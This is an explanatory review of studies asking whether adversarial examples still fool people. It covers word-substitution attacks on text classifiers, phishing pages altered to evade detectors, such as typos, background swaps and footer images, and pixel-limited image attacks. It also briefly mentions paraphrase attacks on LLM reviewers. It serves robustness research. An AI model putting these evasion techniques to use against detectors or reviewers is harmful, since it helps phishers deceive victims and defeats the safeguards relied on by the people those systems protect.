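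Grammar and fluency need separate checks. LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, applies thousands of handwritten rules. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the text. It equals e^H, where H is the cross-entropy from the previous section. A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain as if 20 words were equally likely at each position.

### Why a reversed sentence can score as similar

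TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just" in a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". The classifier had rated the original negative with 84% confidence, and it rated the new version positive with almost 100%. But the swap also changed the review's meaning, because the original says the film isn't memorable and the new version says it is, if only barely. The two words can be swapped without changing the meaning in some sentences, such as "I had hardly sat down when the phone rang", which may be why their vectors are close.

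A simplified sentence encoder shows how little a single word counts. Suppose the encoder adds up the vectors of the eight words in "a ho-hum affair always watchable yet hardly memorable". Each vector has length 1, and different words are at right angles to each other. If the substitute has a similarity of c to the word it replaces, the two sentences have a similarity of

(7 + c) / 8

With c = 0.5, the lowest value TextFooler allows, the similarity score is 0.94. An unrelated word, with c = 0, still gives 0.875. In a 50-word review, a single substitute with c = 0.5 gives 0.99. Real encoders also take word order and context into account, but "just memorable" still passed TextFooler's encoder check.

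Word embeddings have a related weakness. Software learns them from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites such as "good" and "bad" often appear in the same contexts, so they can get similar vectors. TextFooler uses embeddings that researchers have adjusted to push opposites apart, but each word still has only one vector for all its meanings. *SemAttack* gives the example of "experienced", which means "skilled" in a complaint about sales staff and "encountered" in one about a shopping centre. The attack therefore uses the surrounding sentence to compute a separate vector for each use of a word.

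Some attacks hide a word and use a language model to fill the gap, but the model may suggest a word with the opposite meaning because it fits the context just as well. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that replaces words this way and also deletes some. The attack did well on automatic measures, but human raters found that only 7% of a sample of its texts kept their meaning, while 63% had a different meaning and 30% made no sense. Nearly all the sampled texts targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, which may have required larger changes than usual.

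### Asking whether the meaning survived

Earlier researchers sometimes asked people to rate how similar two texts were. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argue that this question favours the attack, because people call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed. Morris and colleagues instead asked raters whether they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning".

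They took 100 successful alterations for each combination of attack and dataset, and collected ten ratings of each. Ratings ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and they required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those from GeneticAttack, an older attack, averaged 2.70. Raters often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer for a text.

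The altered texts also contained mistakes that people rarely make, such as "can't compares". For half of TextFooler's texts, LanguageTool found more errors in the altered version than in the original. In another test, people saw a mixture of original and altered film reviews and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time. They suspected 57% of the altered reviews and 19% of the originals.

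Morris and colleagues then used ratings to set stricter limits. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Based on the answers, they set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. With this limit, they generated texts at five minimum sentence similarities, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had people rate 100 texts at each level. At 0.98, raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. These limits apply only to the embeddings and sentence encoder used in the study, because another encoder may give the same pair of sentences a different score.

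The new version of TextFooler used both limits and rejected any substitute that introduced a grammar error LanguageTool could find. The table compares it with the original version. In the last two datasets, which raters did not judge, the classifier has to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other.

| Dataset | Rating for preserved meaning | Attack success rate |
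|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | – | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, and the word limit contributed most to the drop. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the success rate rose from 10.6% to 52.9% without the word limit, to 28.7% without the sentence limit, and only to 11.6% without the grammar check.

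Some attacks still worked under the stricter limits. In one, changing "skip the film" to "skip the films" made the classifier rate a negative review as positive. Readers would still see the review as negative, so the classifier made an error.

However, the fall in the success rate does not measure how many of the earlier successes were invalid, because a limit strict enough to stop most bad substitutes also rejects some good ones. TextFooler had fooled the classifier by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers might accept, but the stricter version found no way to alter that review. The raters who helped to set the word limit saw the words outside any sentence, so the limit may exclude substitutes that work well in a particular context. Some bad texts probably still pass, because the average rating was only about 4 and individual texts could have scored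 lower.

Loose checks had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, which suggested that it searched better. When Morris and colleagues applied the same checks to both, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, with rates of 95.0% to TextFooler's 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones. But GeneticAttack was much slower. Under the strict limits, it needed about 4,400 queries to the classifier per text, while TextFooler needed 27.

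### Which scores agreed with readers

*Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) compared several automatic scores with people's ratings of three attacks. BLEU, a machine translation score that counts shared words and phrases, was the least useful. On short Yelp reviews, texts from an attack called HotFlip had BLEU scores of 80 to 93 out of 100, but raters considered them poor paraphrases. The sentence encoder separated the attacks better. When the attacks had lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 75%, TextFooler's texts scored 84 with the encoder and HotFlip's scored 38, while their BLEU scores were 88.5 and 80. The raters also preferred TextFooler.

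Automatic fluency scores gave mixed results. A language model trained to recognise acceptable sentences rated jumbled words as very acceptable. A score that compares the probability of the altered text with that of the original agreed well with the raters on these three attacks. But on another attack, whose sentences the researchers describe as incoherent, it sometimes rated the altered texts slightly more fluent than the originals.

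This agreement is between averages for each attack, based on 50 texts per attack in each setting. A score that ranks three attacks correctly may still be wrong about many individual texts, and each text has to be checked. The researchers did not try to automate the check for label preservation, which they consider "inherently a human decision". Their raters found that all three attacks tended to succeed by changing the text's actual sentiment.

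### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Most early studies of word-replacement attacks had ten participants or fewer, if any. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people, 200 of them through a paid crowdsourcing platform. They used nine attacks on classifiers for IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews, and limited the texts to 50 words.

Each participant first saw five altered and five original reviews in random order, never two versions of the same review. They labelled each review positive or negative, rated how clear it was, and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered reviews and had to pick out the changed words, knowing how many there were. Finally, they compared these four with their originals.

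Participants gave altered reviews the correct label 71.86% of the time and original reviews 88.78% of the time, so the alterations raised the error rate by about 17 percentage points. The paper's introduction highlights the 28.14% error rate on altered reviews, which does not subtract the 11.22% error rate on the originals.

How many of the altered reviews the attacks damaged depends on the kind of damage. To produce this increase, they would have to damage about 22% of the reviews if the damage completely reversed the sentiment, or about 44% if it only made the reviews ambiguous, so that readers guessed.

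The average also hides large differences between attacks.

| Attack | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
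| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Original reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Readers did barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time, at identifying the original sentiment of reviews altered by BAE or CLARE. For the four attacks at the bottom of the list, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant. With about 210 answers per attack, chance cannot explain a difference of 30 points. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack all use a language model to fill gaps in the text, which probably explains why they changed the sentiment so often.

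An attack could do well on one measure and badly on another. Reviews altered by BAE aroused less suspicion than most but often lost their original sentiment. Kuleshov's attack preserved the sentiment, but the altered reviews looked suspicious. Texts altered by TextFooler kept their label almost as often as unaltered texts did, but readers rated their preservation of meaning at only 2.47, on a scale where 2 means "somehow" and 3 means "almost". This is consistent with the middling ratings in Morris and colleagues' study.

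Participants suspected 60.3% of altered reviews and 21.4% of originals. If half the reviews were altered, they would be right 69.5% of the time, close to the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues chose equal numbers of reviews with few and many changes. Reviews with more changed words looked more suspicious, so participants would probably suspect fewer altered reviews from an attack that usually changes only a few words.

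When participants knew how many words had changed, they identified 52.38% of them. Without this information, they found 45.28% of the changed words in the reviews they already suspected. The paper gives no figure for guessing, but given the number of changes in the selected reviews, picking words at random would have found roughly 18%, so readers did much better than chance.

Unclear meaning was the strongest sign of an alteration. Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews they found unclear but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, not much more than the rate for originals.

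The grammar results are harder to interpret. Readers who saw both versions said the attack had introduced errors in 40.6% of cases, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar checkers cannot replace people. They also report that people were less suspicious of altered reviews with grammar errors than of those without. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors, and the analysis may have reversed the answers. That would also explain why people apparently found fewer errors in reviews with more changes, and why the attack with the fewest errors in one part of the questionnaire had the most in another. It would not affect the 40.6% figure, which comes from a differently worded question.

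### A benchmark that discarded most of its examples

Human filtering removed far more texts from AdvGLUE, a benchmark that tests how well language models withstand altered text. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks, including classifying sentiment and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Automatic filters then removed examples that failed to fool all three models in the study, as well as word-replacement examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed. For attacks that rewrite whole sentences, the filters kept the versions with the highest similarity scores to the original.

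People then labelled the generated examples. Only about 10% received the original label from at least four of five annotators. The rest had changed in meaning or confused the annotators.

This test is stricter than the one Dyrmishi and colleagues used, but that cannot explain the whole gap. If each annotator independently gave the correct label 71.86% of the time, as readers did for altered reviews, about 57% of texts would still get at least four correct labels out of five. About 90% would at the 88.78% rate for original reviews.

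The tasks in AdvGLUE may explain part of the rest. When a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, changing a name or number can change the correct answer, though it would not affect the sentiment of a review. The automatic filters may also have made the problem worse, because they kept only examples that changed the answers of three models. If an attack reverses a sentence's meaning, good models should all change their answers, so this rule favours texts whose correct label has changed.

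Even after the filtering, the language model ELECTRA scored only 41.69 on AdvGLUE, compared with 93.16 on the original tasks. Many valid examples can therefore fool a model, but the scores don't measure how often an attack produces such examples, because Wang and colleagues selected examples for their ability to fool models and included some that people wrote by hand.

### Keeping the label without keeping the meaning

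Word-replacement attacks did very badly against translation metrics, which are programs that score machine translations by comparing them with the source text or a human translation. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) explains this with the example of changing "Bill is rich" to "Tom is rich", which leaves the sentiment unchanged but is a serious error in a translation.

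The attacks started with 440 German-to-English translations that all the metrics had placed in their top third. The aim was to move each one into the bottom third by changing a few words without making it less accurate. BERT-Attack and TextFooler often lowered the score. But three of the researchers examined 240 of the altered translations and found that only about 9% were as accurate as before. In one of these, "says" had become "states". In a less accurate one, "too early for that" had become "too after for that", so a metric would be right to give it a lower score.

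Leiter and colleagues sampled only from the best and worst 10% of altered translations, ranked by similarity scores and new grammar errors, so the 9% is not an average for all successful attacks. They had also agreed no guidelines in advance. The three often disagreed about whether a translation had become worse or much worse, but they agreed fairly well on whether it had changed at all (0.64 for agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect).

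The contrast with TextFooler's 85.9% label preservation on reviews comes largely from the difference between the tasks. A review has only two possible labels, and many changes of meaning don't affect which one applies. For a translation, preserving the label means preserving the meaning. A success rate against a sentiment classifier is therefore weak evidence about tasks where details matter.

An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes modern from Shakespearean English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the label.

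### Paraphrases written by language models

Attackers no longer have to replace words one at a time, because current language models can rewrite a whole passage fluently. The reader studies up to 2023 are therefore better evidence about the old attacks than about what an attacker can do now. Researchers still develop word-replacement attacks but evaluate them differently. In *LBA* (2026), the language model GPT-4o judged whether altered texts kept their meaning and read fluently, and human evaluators also classified the texts.

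*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) had people rate research abstracts that a language model had rewritten as part of an attack. The rewritten abstracts scored about as well as ordinary paraphrases on both preserving the original meaning and sounding natural. Abstracts from PAIR, an attack that does not explicitly try to preserve meaning, were much less faithful, but the study found no significant difference in naturalness between the methods.

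On this evidence, fluent text is no longer a sign that an attack has kept the meaning. Awkward wording often alerted readers to the older attacks, but a language model can change the content of an abstract without writing awkwardly. Raters therefore have to compare both versions closely, and for a research abstract they may need to know the subject. The result applies to only one kind of text, and individual abstracts could still contain small but important changes even when average ratings are similar.

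Word overlap is also less useful when whole sentences are paraphrased. Leiter and colleagues give the example of "Jane loves Joe", with the paraphrase "It is Joe that Jane adores" and the non-paraphrase "Joe loves Jane". The simplified encoder from earlier only adds up word vectors, so it would give the non-paraphrase a similarity of 1, because it has the same words as the original, and the paraphrase a lower score. A strict similarity limit would therefore accept the non-paraphrase and reject the paraphrase.

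In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and three language models try to change a classifier's prediction by paraphrasing a statement. Each model has up to ten attempts and receives the classifier's responses to earlier ones. Human raters then judge the models' rewrites. Nobody edits or selects these beforehand, since the ratings would otherwise partly reflect the skill of whoever chose the texts.

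### Attackers who do not need natural text

Some attackers do not care whether their wording looks suspicious. Morris and colleagues describe someone who distributes illegal PDF copies and alters the text to get past a filter. The people who download the files know about the changes and do not mind them as long as the content is still readable. Deliberate misspellings can work the same way. Readers easily recognise "fo01ish" as an insult, even though no one would take it for normal writing.

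These attackers can ignore plausibility, but they still have to preserve the meaning for their readers. Someone spreading fake news usually needs the text to be plausible as well. Dyrmishi and colleagues show an altered news story that mentions a "Donald Hobo", and argue that it would not deceive anyone even if it got past the detector. They make an exception for attacks on systems that neither involve nor affect people, where human judgement of the text may not matter.

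How useful the altered texts are can therefore depend on the attacker's goal. TextFooler's reviews kept their sentiment for readers almost as often as unaltered ones, so they would serve an attacker who only needs a negative review to stay negative well. They would be less useful if they also had to look genuine, because readers suspected more than six in ten of them.

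## Phishing pages: plausible to the intended victim

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank, shop or email service to get visitors to enter their passwords. A detector may block the page before the browser displays it. A page that evades the detector still fails if no visitor mistakes it for the real site.

Detectors miss some phishing pages that are poor imitations of the originals. *VisualPhishNet* (2019) presents a detector that compares screenshots, and many of the phishing pages it matched to the wrong website were of this kind. In an online survey, only 3% of users said they would trust such pages, compared with 65% for pages that looked more like the originals.

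### Four alterations and 470 participants

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether pages altered to evade a detector still deceive people. They first trained a detector that reads a page's HTML code. It recognised 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept versions that the detector missed:

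- a row of small images at the bottom of the page
- typos in the text, such as "Adibe" for "Adobe"
- a visible password, "123456", in the password field
- a new background image

They also used 28 pages that criminals had put online and that had passed a commercial detector in July 2022.

The 470 participants, all from the United States, each saw screenshots of seven legitimate and eight phishing pages in random order, one for each of 15 well-known brands. The 235 people in the baseline group saw only unaltered phishing pages. The other 235 saw four of the criminals' pages and one page with each laboratory alteration. Participants rated each page from 1 (definitely phishing) to 6 (definitely legitimate), with no neutral option, and explained their answer.

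The two groups were about equally good at recognising legitimate pages (86% and 88%). The baseline group recognised 51% of the phishing pages and the other group 62%. To compare the types of page, Yuan and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression. If p is the probability that a participant classifies a page correctly, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β_type + β_known + β_visits + u

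where β_type depends on the type of page, the next two terms on whether the participant knows the brand and how often they visit its website, and u on the individual participant. The last term allows for the fact that some people are better at the task than others. The table converts the published coefficients into odds ratios. A ratio of 2 would mean that the odds of recognising the page were twice those for unaltered phishing.

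| Phishing pages | Recognised | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% | 1 |
| New background | 50–56% | 0.93 (0.70–1.23) |
| Footer images | 50–56% | 1.05 (0.79–1.39) |
| Visible password | 50–56% | 1.20 (0.91–1.60) |
| Criminals' pages | 63% | 1.62 (1.36–1.93) |
| Typos | 85% | 5.60 (3.84–8.18) |

Participants recognised the criminals' pages and pages with typos significantly more often than unaltered phishing pages (p < 0.001 for both). The study found no significant difference for the other three alterations.

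Showing that the three alterations put the attacker at no disadvantage would take an equivalence test. The interval for the visible password, for example, is compatible with a recognition rate of about 62%. All the intervals are probably too narrow, because the model accounts for differences between participants but not between individual pages. Each laboratory alteration appeared on only 15 pages, so a few unusually good or bad imitations could shift the result.

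The criminals' pages are harder to compare with the rest. They imitated only eight of the 15 brands, and they were not altered versions of the pages that the baseline group saw. Researchers had listed blurry logos, cropped images and odd background patterns as possible evasion tricks, but only the criminals know whether these were deliberate. Some of the pages may have been careless work that happened to get past the detector.

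### Why the comparison needs unaltered phishing

Participants recognised about half of the phishing pages with the new background as phishing, but mistook only 12% of legitimate pages for phishing. They recognised unaltered phishing pages about as often as those with the new background, so most of the suspicion probably came from faults that the pages already had. Without the baseline group, a researcher might have concluded that the new background gave many pages away.

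The participants' comments support this explanation. Yuan and colleagues sorted 89 comments on pages with a new background, and only three gave the background as a reason for suspicion. Another 43 came from people who recognised the page as phishing for other reasons, such as "too many big competing brands at the top". Only 11 of 137 comments on the visible password identified it as a warning sign, compared with 69 of 93 comments on typos.

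There is no sign that the second group was more suspicious in general, because it rejected slightly fewer legitimate pages than the baseline group did. However, everyone in the second group saw a page with typos, which may have made them look for spelling mistakes on the other pages. It may also have made neatly written phishing pages seem more trustworthy. One participant who judged a page legitimate cited its good grammar and spelling. Showing the second group unaltered phishing pages as well would have exposed both kinds of page to the same influence.

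The baseline also helps to estimate how much an attacker gains from an alteration. Suppose the detector blocks 98% of unaltered phishing pages, as in the laboratory test, and visitors recognise phishing pages as often as the participants did. If 100 people try to open unaltered pages, about two reach the page and one is deceived. If they open altered pages that all evade the detector, about 50 are deceived by pages with a new background and 15 by pages with typos. Adding typos is therefore much better for the attacker than leaving the page unaltered, though less effective than changing the background.

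### Small typos and large backgrounds

A check that measures visual change would rank these alterations in the wrong order. In a full-screen image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, about two million in total, replacing one letter might change 100 pixels, while a new background could change more than a million. A limit on changed pixels would therefore accept the typo and reject the background, although participants recognised 85% of the pages with typos as phishing and only about half of those with a new background.

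Averaging the change over the whole page makes the problem worse, because a wrong letter in a company's name counts no more than a speck in the background. People read the name and know how it should be spelled. They may not remember the background, and companies sometimes change theirs. A spellchecker would be a better check for typos, but it would not detect a suspicious background.

How an alteration fits the page also seems to matter. Participants recognised 57% of pages as phishing when the new background clashed with other elements, but only 46% when it blended in. For footer images, they recognised 58% of short pages and 27% of long ones, where they had to scroll down to see the images. Yuan and colleagues attribute this gap to the scrolling, but that probably explains only part of it. An alteration that nobody sees should not change the recognition rate, and 27% is far below the 51%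 for unaltered phishing pages. The long pages imitated only two brands, Bank of America and Dropbox, and may have been unusually convincing even before they were altered.

### Participants who know what to look for

*SOK* (2019), a survey of phishing research, lists whether participants know a study's purpose as one of the ways such experiments differ. Yuan and colleagues told participants that their study was about recognising phishing and briefly introduced the subject. This is called priming, and it makes people more watchful than they would be when logging in to pay a bill. The researchers did this deliberately, to estimate the best performance that could be expected. Participants still missed about half of the unaltered phishing pages, so distracted people would probably miss more.

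The recognition rates come from people who were at least as vigilant as real visitors would be, but real visitors have information the screenshots left out. They can see the page's address, try its links and remember the message that brought them there. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most people could not use web addresses effectively, though an address might still help in combination with other signs.

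Priming could also affect the comparison between alterations. Spelling mistakes are a well-known warning sign, so people who are looking for phishing may check for them first, but someone in a hurry to log in might not read the text closely enough to notice them.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, tried to avoid priming participants by advertising their questionnaire on social media as a "Website Content Perception Survey" and not mentioning phishing. The 126 participants, mostly from German-speaking countries, saw 20 screenshots. Two showed legitimate pages, and 18 showed real phishing pages that had evaded part of a commercial detector. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed "a webpage of a popular brand".

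The phishing pages received an average rating of about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. Only 8% of the 103 German-speaking participants rated the first page, an imitation of Instagram, at 3 or less, but 59% did so for a crude imitation of Netflix near the end.

Draganovic and colleagues put the most convincing pages first so that obvious fakes would not alert people early. But because everyone saw the pages in the same order, the later drop in ratings could come from worse imitations, growing suspicion or both. The researchers acknowledge that a random order could have helped separate these causes.

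Yuan and colleagues object that people who do not know they are judging phishing may give unreliable answers. The wording of the question supports this objection, because someone who sees the Netflix logo may agree that a page shows a popular brand without believing that Netflix made the page or being willing to enter a password. Asking directly whether a page is genuine would avoid the ambiguity but prime participants to look for fakes. A study could instead give people an ordinary task that involves logging in and record whether they stop, but it would have to protect their real passwords.

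They also object that the earlier study included no phishing pages that the detector had caught. Without them, the study can show that people accept many of the pages that evade a detector, but not whether evasion made those pages more or less convincing. The study also included only two legitimate pages, too few to estimate how often participants doubt genuine ones.

### Victims, moderators and analysts

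The plausibility test in the first section, π(z), assigns each object a single result, but people can disagree about whether the same page is plausible. The notation π_o(z), where o is the observer, would be more precise. For a large group of possible victims, the useful figure is the share who accept the page as genuine, because an attacker who sends a link to thousands of people can profit even if most of them recognise the fraud.

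A moderator who handles reports of suspicious pages already has a reason to doubt them, and may take down a page that one visitor in three would believe. A trained analyst can also read the page's code or compare it with the real site. Attackers would prefer to fool moderators and analysts too, because their pages would stay online longer, but they can steal passwords before either one looks.

In Draganovic and colleagues' study, most participants accepted many of the pages that security staff had confirmed were phishing. A commercial detector had been unable to classify these pages with confidence and had queued them for the staff to review. The study doesn't measure how often the staff are right, because the researchers received only pages that the staff had recognised as phishing. The staff also knew that the detector had flagged the pages as suspicious.

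A general interest in computers seems to help less. Draganovic and colleagues compared 75 people heavily involved with IT with 48 who used it only for entertainment or when necessary. The two groups rated the first four phishing pages about equally (4.46 and 4.56), but the IT enthusiasts were more sceptical of the last ten pages, which were all phishing (3.65 against 4.10). Each person gave many ratings, but the significance tests treated them all as independent, so the second difference is less certain than the tests imply.

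In Yuan and colleagues' study, participants who already knew about phishing classified 3.6 percentage points more pages correctly than those who did not. Security knowledge had no detectable effect, but only 30 of the 470 participants reported having any, and the confidence interval for its effect runs from about 6 points worse to 5 points better. Those 30 participants were also not necessarily security analysts.

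People did slightly worse on brands whose websites they visited more often. Yuan and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes people overconfident. Differences between brands may also explain the result. Some brands may have had both more regular visitors and better imitations, and the regression does not adjust for individual brands.

### Similarity ratings and simulated victims

A later study, *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used language models to imitate four login pages and asked 61 paid participants how closely each imitation resembled the real page shown next to it. The average similarity rating was 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 5. As in the side-by-side comparisons of source code, participants could notice differences that a victim, who usually sees only the imitation, might miss.

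High similarity can also make a page easier for a detector to catch. GPT 4.1's imitations of Amazon had an average rating of 3.50, and Phishpedia, a detector that relies on logos, flagged 86.5% of all of them. GPT 5's imitations had an average rating of 3.00, but Phishpedia flagged only 3.2%. Most of GPT 5's pages did not contain Amazon's name, which might make a visitor suspicious. The average ratings come from only about ten ratings each, and the researchers chose pages from across the quality range, so the rated pages may not be typical.

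Ji and colleagues used GPT 5 to sort pages into rough levels of similarity before sampling them, but had people do the ratings. Some researchers of phishing emails simulate the victims too. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) notes that experiments with people are slow and expensive, and describes earlier work that gave GPT-4 different personality traits to imitate how people react to phishing emails. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), language models receive emails and decide whether to click on links. The models are told to watch for phishing, so they are primed much like Yuan and colleagues' participants.

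A model that is good at detecting phishing may be a poor substitute for a victim, because it has to make the same mistakes as people. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) tested whether language models could predict where people click on a page, and found that they missed users' mistakes and predicted what the designer intended better than what users did. That study did not involve phishing, but a simulated visitor could fail in the same way by noticing a strange background that people overlook.

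Yuan and colleagues have released their data and questionnaires, so researchers could show the same screenshots to a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. To replace the participants, the model would have to accept about half of the pages with a new background and reject most of those with typos.

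## Altered images: measuring what people notice

Counting changed pixels would have ranked the altered phishing pages in the wrong order. Researchers who attack image classifiers have nevertheless relied on similar limits for years, because a computer can check them instantly. A common one is

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where δᵢ is the change to pixel value i. The left side is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. If values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a limit of 4/255 lets each one move by about 1.6% of the range. The L0 norm instead counts the changed pixels, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers who use such a limit assume that people will not notice a change within it, so they treat the image's class and its appearance as preserved by construction.

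### Where pixel limits fail

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight shift or rotation of an image can produce a large distance from the original, even though people can hardly see the change. In a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The picture looks the same, but the L∞ norm of the change is 1, the highest possible value, so any limit below 1 would wrongly reject the shifted picture.

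The limit also causes false passes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also altered digits within an L∞ limit of 0.4, and people saw a different digit in 37% of the images made by an automated method and 88% of those made by hand. One existing model had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change within this limit could alter its correct answer. It agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade images, because it often kept naming the original digit when people saw another.

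A better distance could reduce these errors, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect distance would place every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. One could then classify a new picture without the classifier under attack, by measuring the picture's distance to one labelled example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest.

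### Distances that imitate human judgement

Researchers have also trained distances on people's opinions. The best known is LPIPS, which *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses as a limit in place of a norm. An image-recognition network processes both images, and software compares the network's internal responses instead of the pixels:

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (gₗₚ(x) − gₗₚ(x′))‖²

Here gₗₚ(x) is the list of responses at layer l and position p, scaled to length 1, and Nₗ is the number of positions in the layer. The weights wₗ come from experiments in which people judged which of two images looked more like a third. Later layers respond to shapes and textures, so a small shift in the image usually matters less than in a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

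However, LPIPS is itself a neural network, so it is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes attacks that produce very different images with a small LPIPS distance, and nearly identical images with a large one. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), changes too small for people to see often reversed which of two images a metric rated as closer to a reference. An attacker who searches for images within an LPIPS limit may therefore find ones that look different from the original despite their small LPIPS distance.

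Even a metric that agreed with people about similarity would not measure plausibility. If an attack turns a blue car red, the image differs visibly from the original photograph, but the car may still look ordinary. Attacks that make large changes like this, without limiting how much the pixels change, produce what researchers call unrestricted adversarial examples.

### A contest with human judges

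*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image and people would decide whether it was valid. The models had to distinguish birds from bicycles. They could abstain on difficult images, but had to answer correctly on at least 80% of ordinary ones. An attacker would break a model by finding an image that all the human judges placed in one class and the model confidently placed in the other. The first model to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize money.

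At least three judges would look at each image. To accept it, each had to be sure that it showed one of the two objects and confident that no other judge would disagree. The object also had to be whole, unobstructed and real, though a photorealistic rendering was allowed. Competitors could appeal to a review board.

Requiring unanimity makes false passes rare but rejects some valid images. If each of three judges independently had a 5% chance of doubting a valid image, together they would reject about 14% of valid images. The rules also tested only the class of the image. A garishly coloured bird could count as a valid attack if all the judges recognised it as a real bird, even if they could all tell that the photograph had been edited.

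The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, which needed no human judges. They expected some models to pass it without being robust in general, and built a simple one that defeated two of the attacks by adding random noise and hiding its confidence scores. According to the contest's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a submission from December 2019 scored 100% against all three. In April 2020, the organisers wrote that they were verifying this result and "preparing to launch" the full contest.

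It seems never to have opened. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the project's last change as September 2020, and Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* page still gave that date in December 2025.

### SCOOTER's three conditions

Seven years after the contest proposal, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, presented a method for testing whether people notice unrestricted attacks. They start with an image that the model classifies correctly, and count the altered version as a valid adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

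1. People most often assign it the same class as the original.
2. The model assigns it a different class.
3. People's average rating of how real it looks differs from that of unaltered images by at most a tolerance Δ.

Fazlija and colleagues call the first condition semantic preservation, but it requires only label preservation. The third is

|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

where R is one person's rating, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), x′ is the altered image, and x is drawn from the collection of originals. They set Δ at 0.2. The average would fall by this much if one rating in five dropped by one step, for example from "probably real" to "unsure".

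Participants rate one image at a time and do not need to see its original, because the comparison is with the whole collection. This fits the definition of plausibility in the first section. It also allows for old or badly lit photographs, because an altered image only has to look as real as the others in the collection.

The experiments tested only the third condition with people. Participants never had to name what an image showed, so some of the counted attacks may have failed the first condition. This is a particular concern for the ACA attack. According to the paper, its images only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object abstractly.

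### Removing participants who are not looking

Fazlija and colleagues recruited people online who said that they were fluent in English and not colour-blind. Participants then had to pass three checks:

- **Colour vision.** They looked at five patterns of coloured dots, four of which contained a digit. A single mistake disqualified them.
- **Comprehension.** They read an explanation of common image edits and had to find the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Someone who guessed would pass about 11% of the time.
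- **Attention.** Six of the 106 images in the main study were checks. Three were heavily distorted, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Failing two of the six disqualified a participant.

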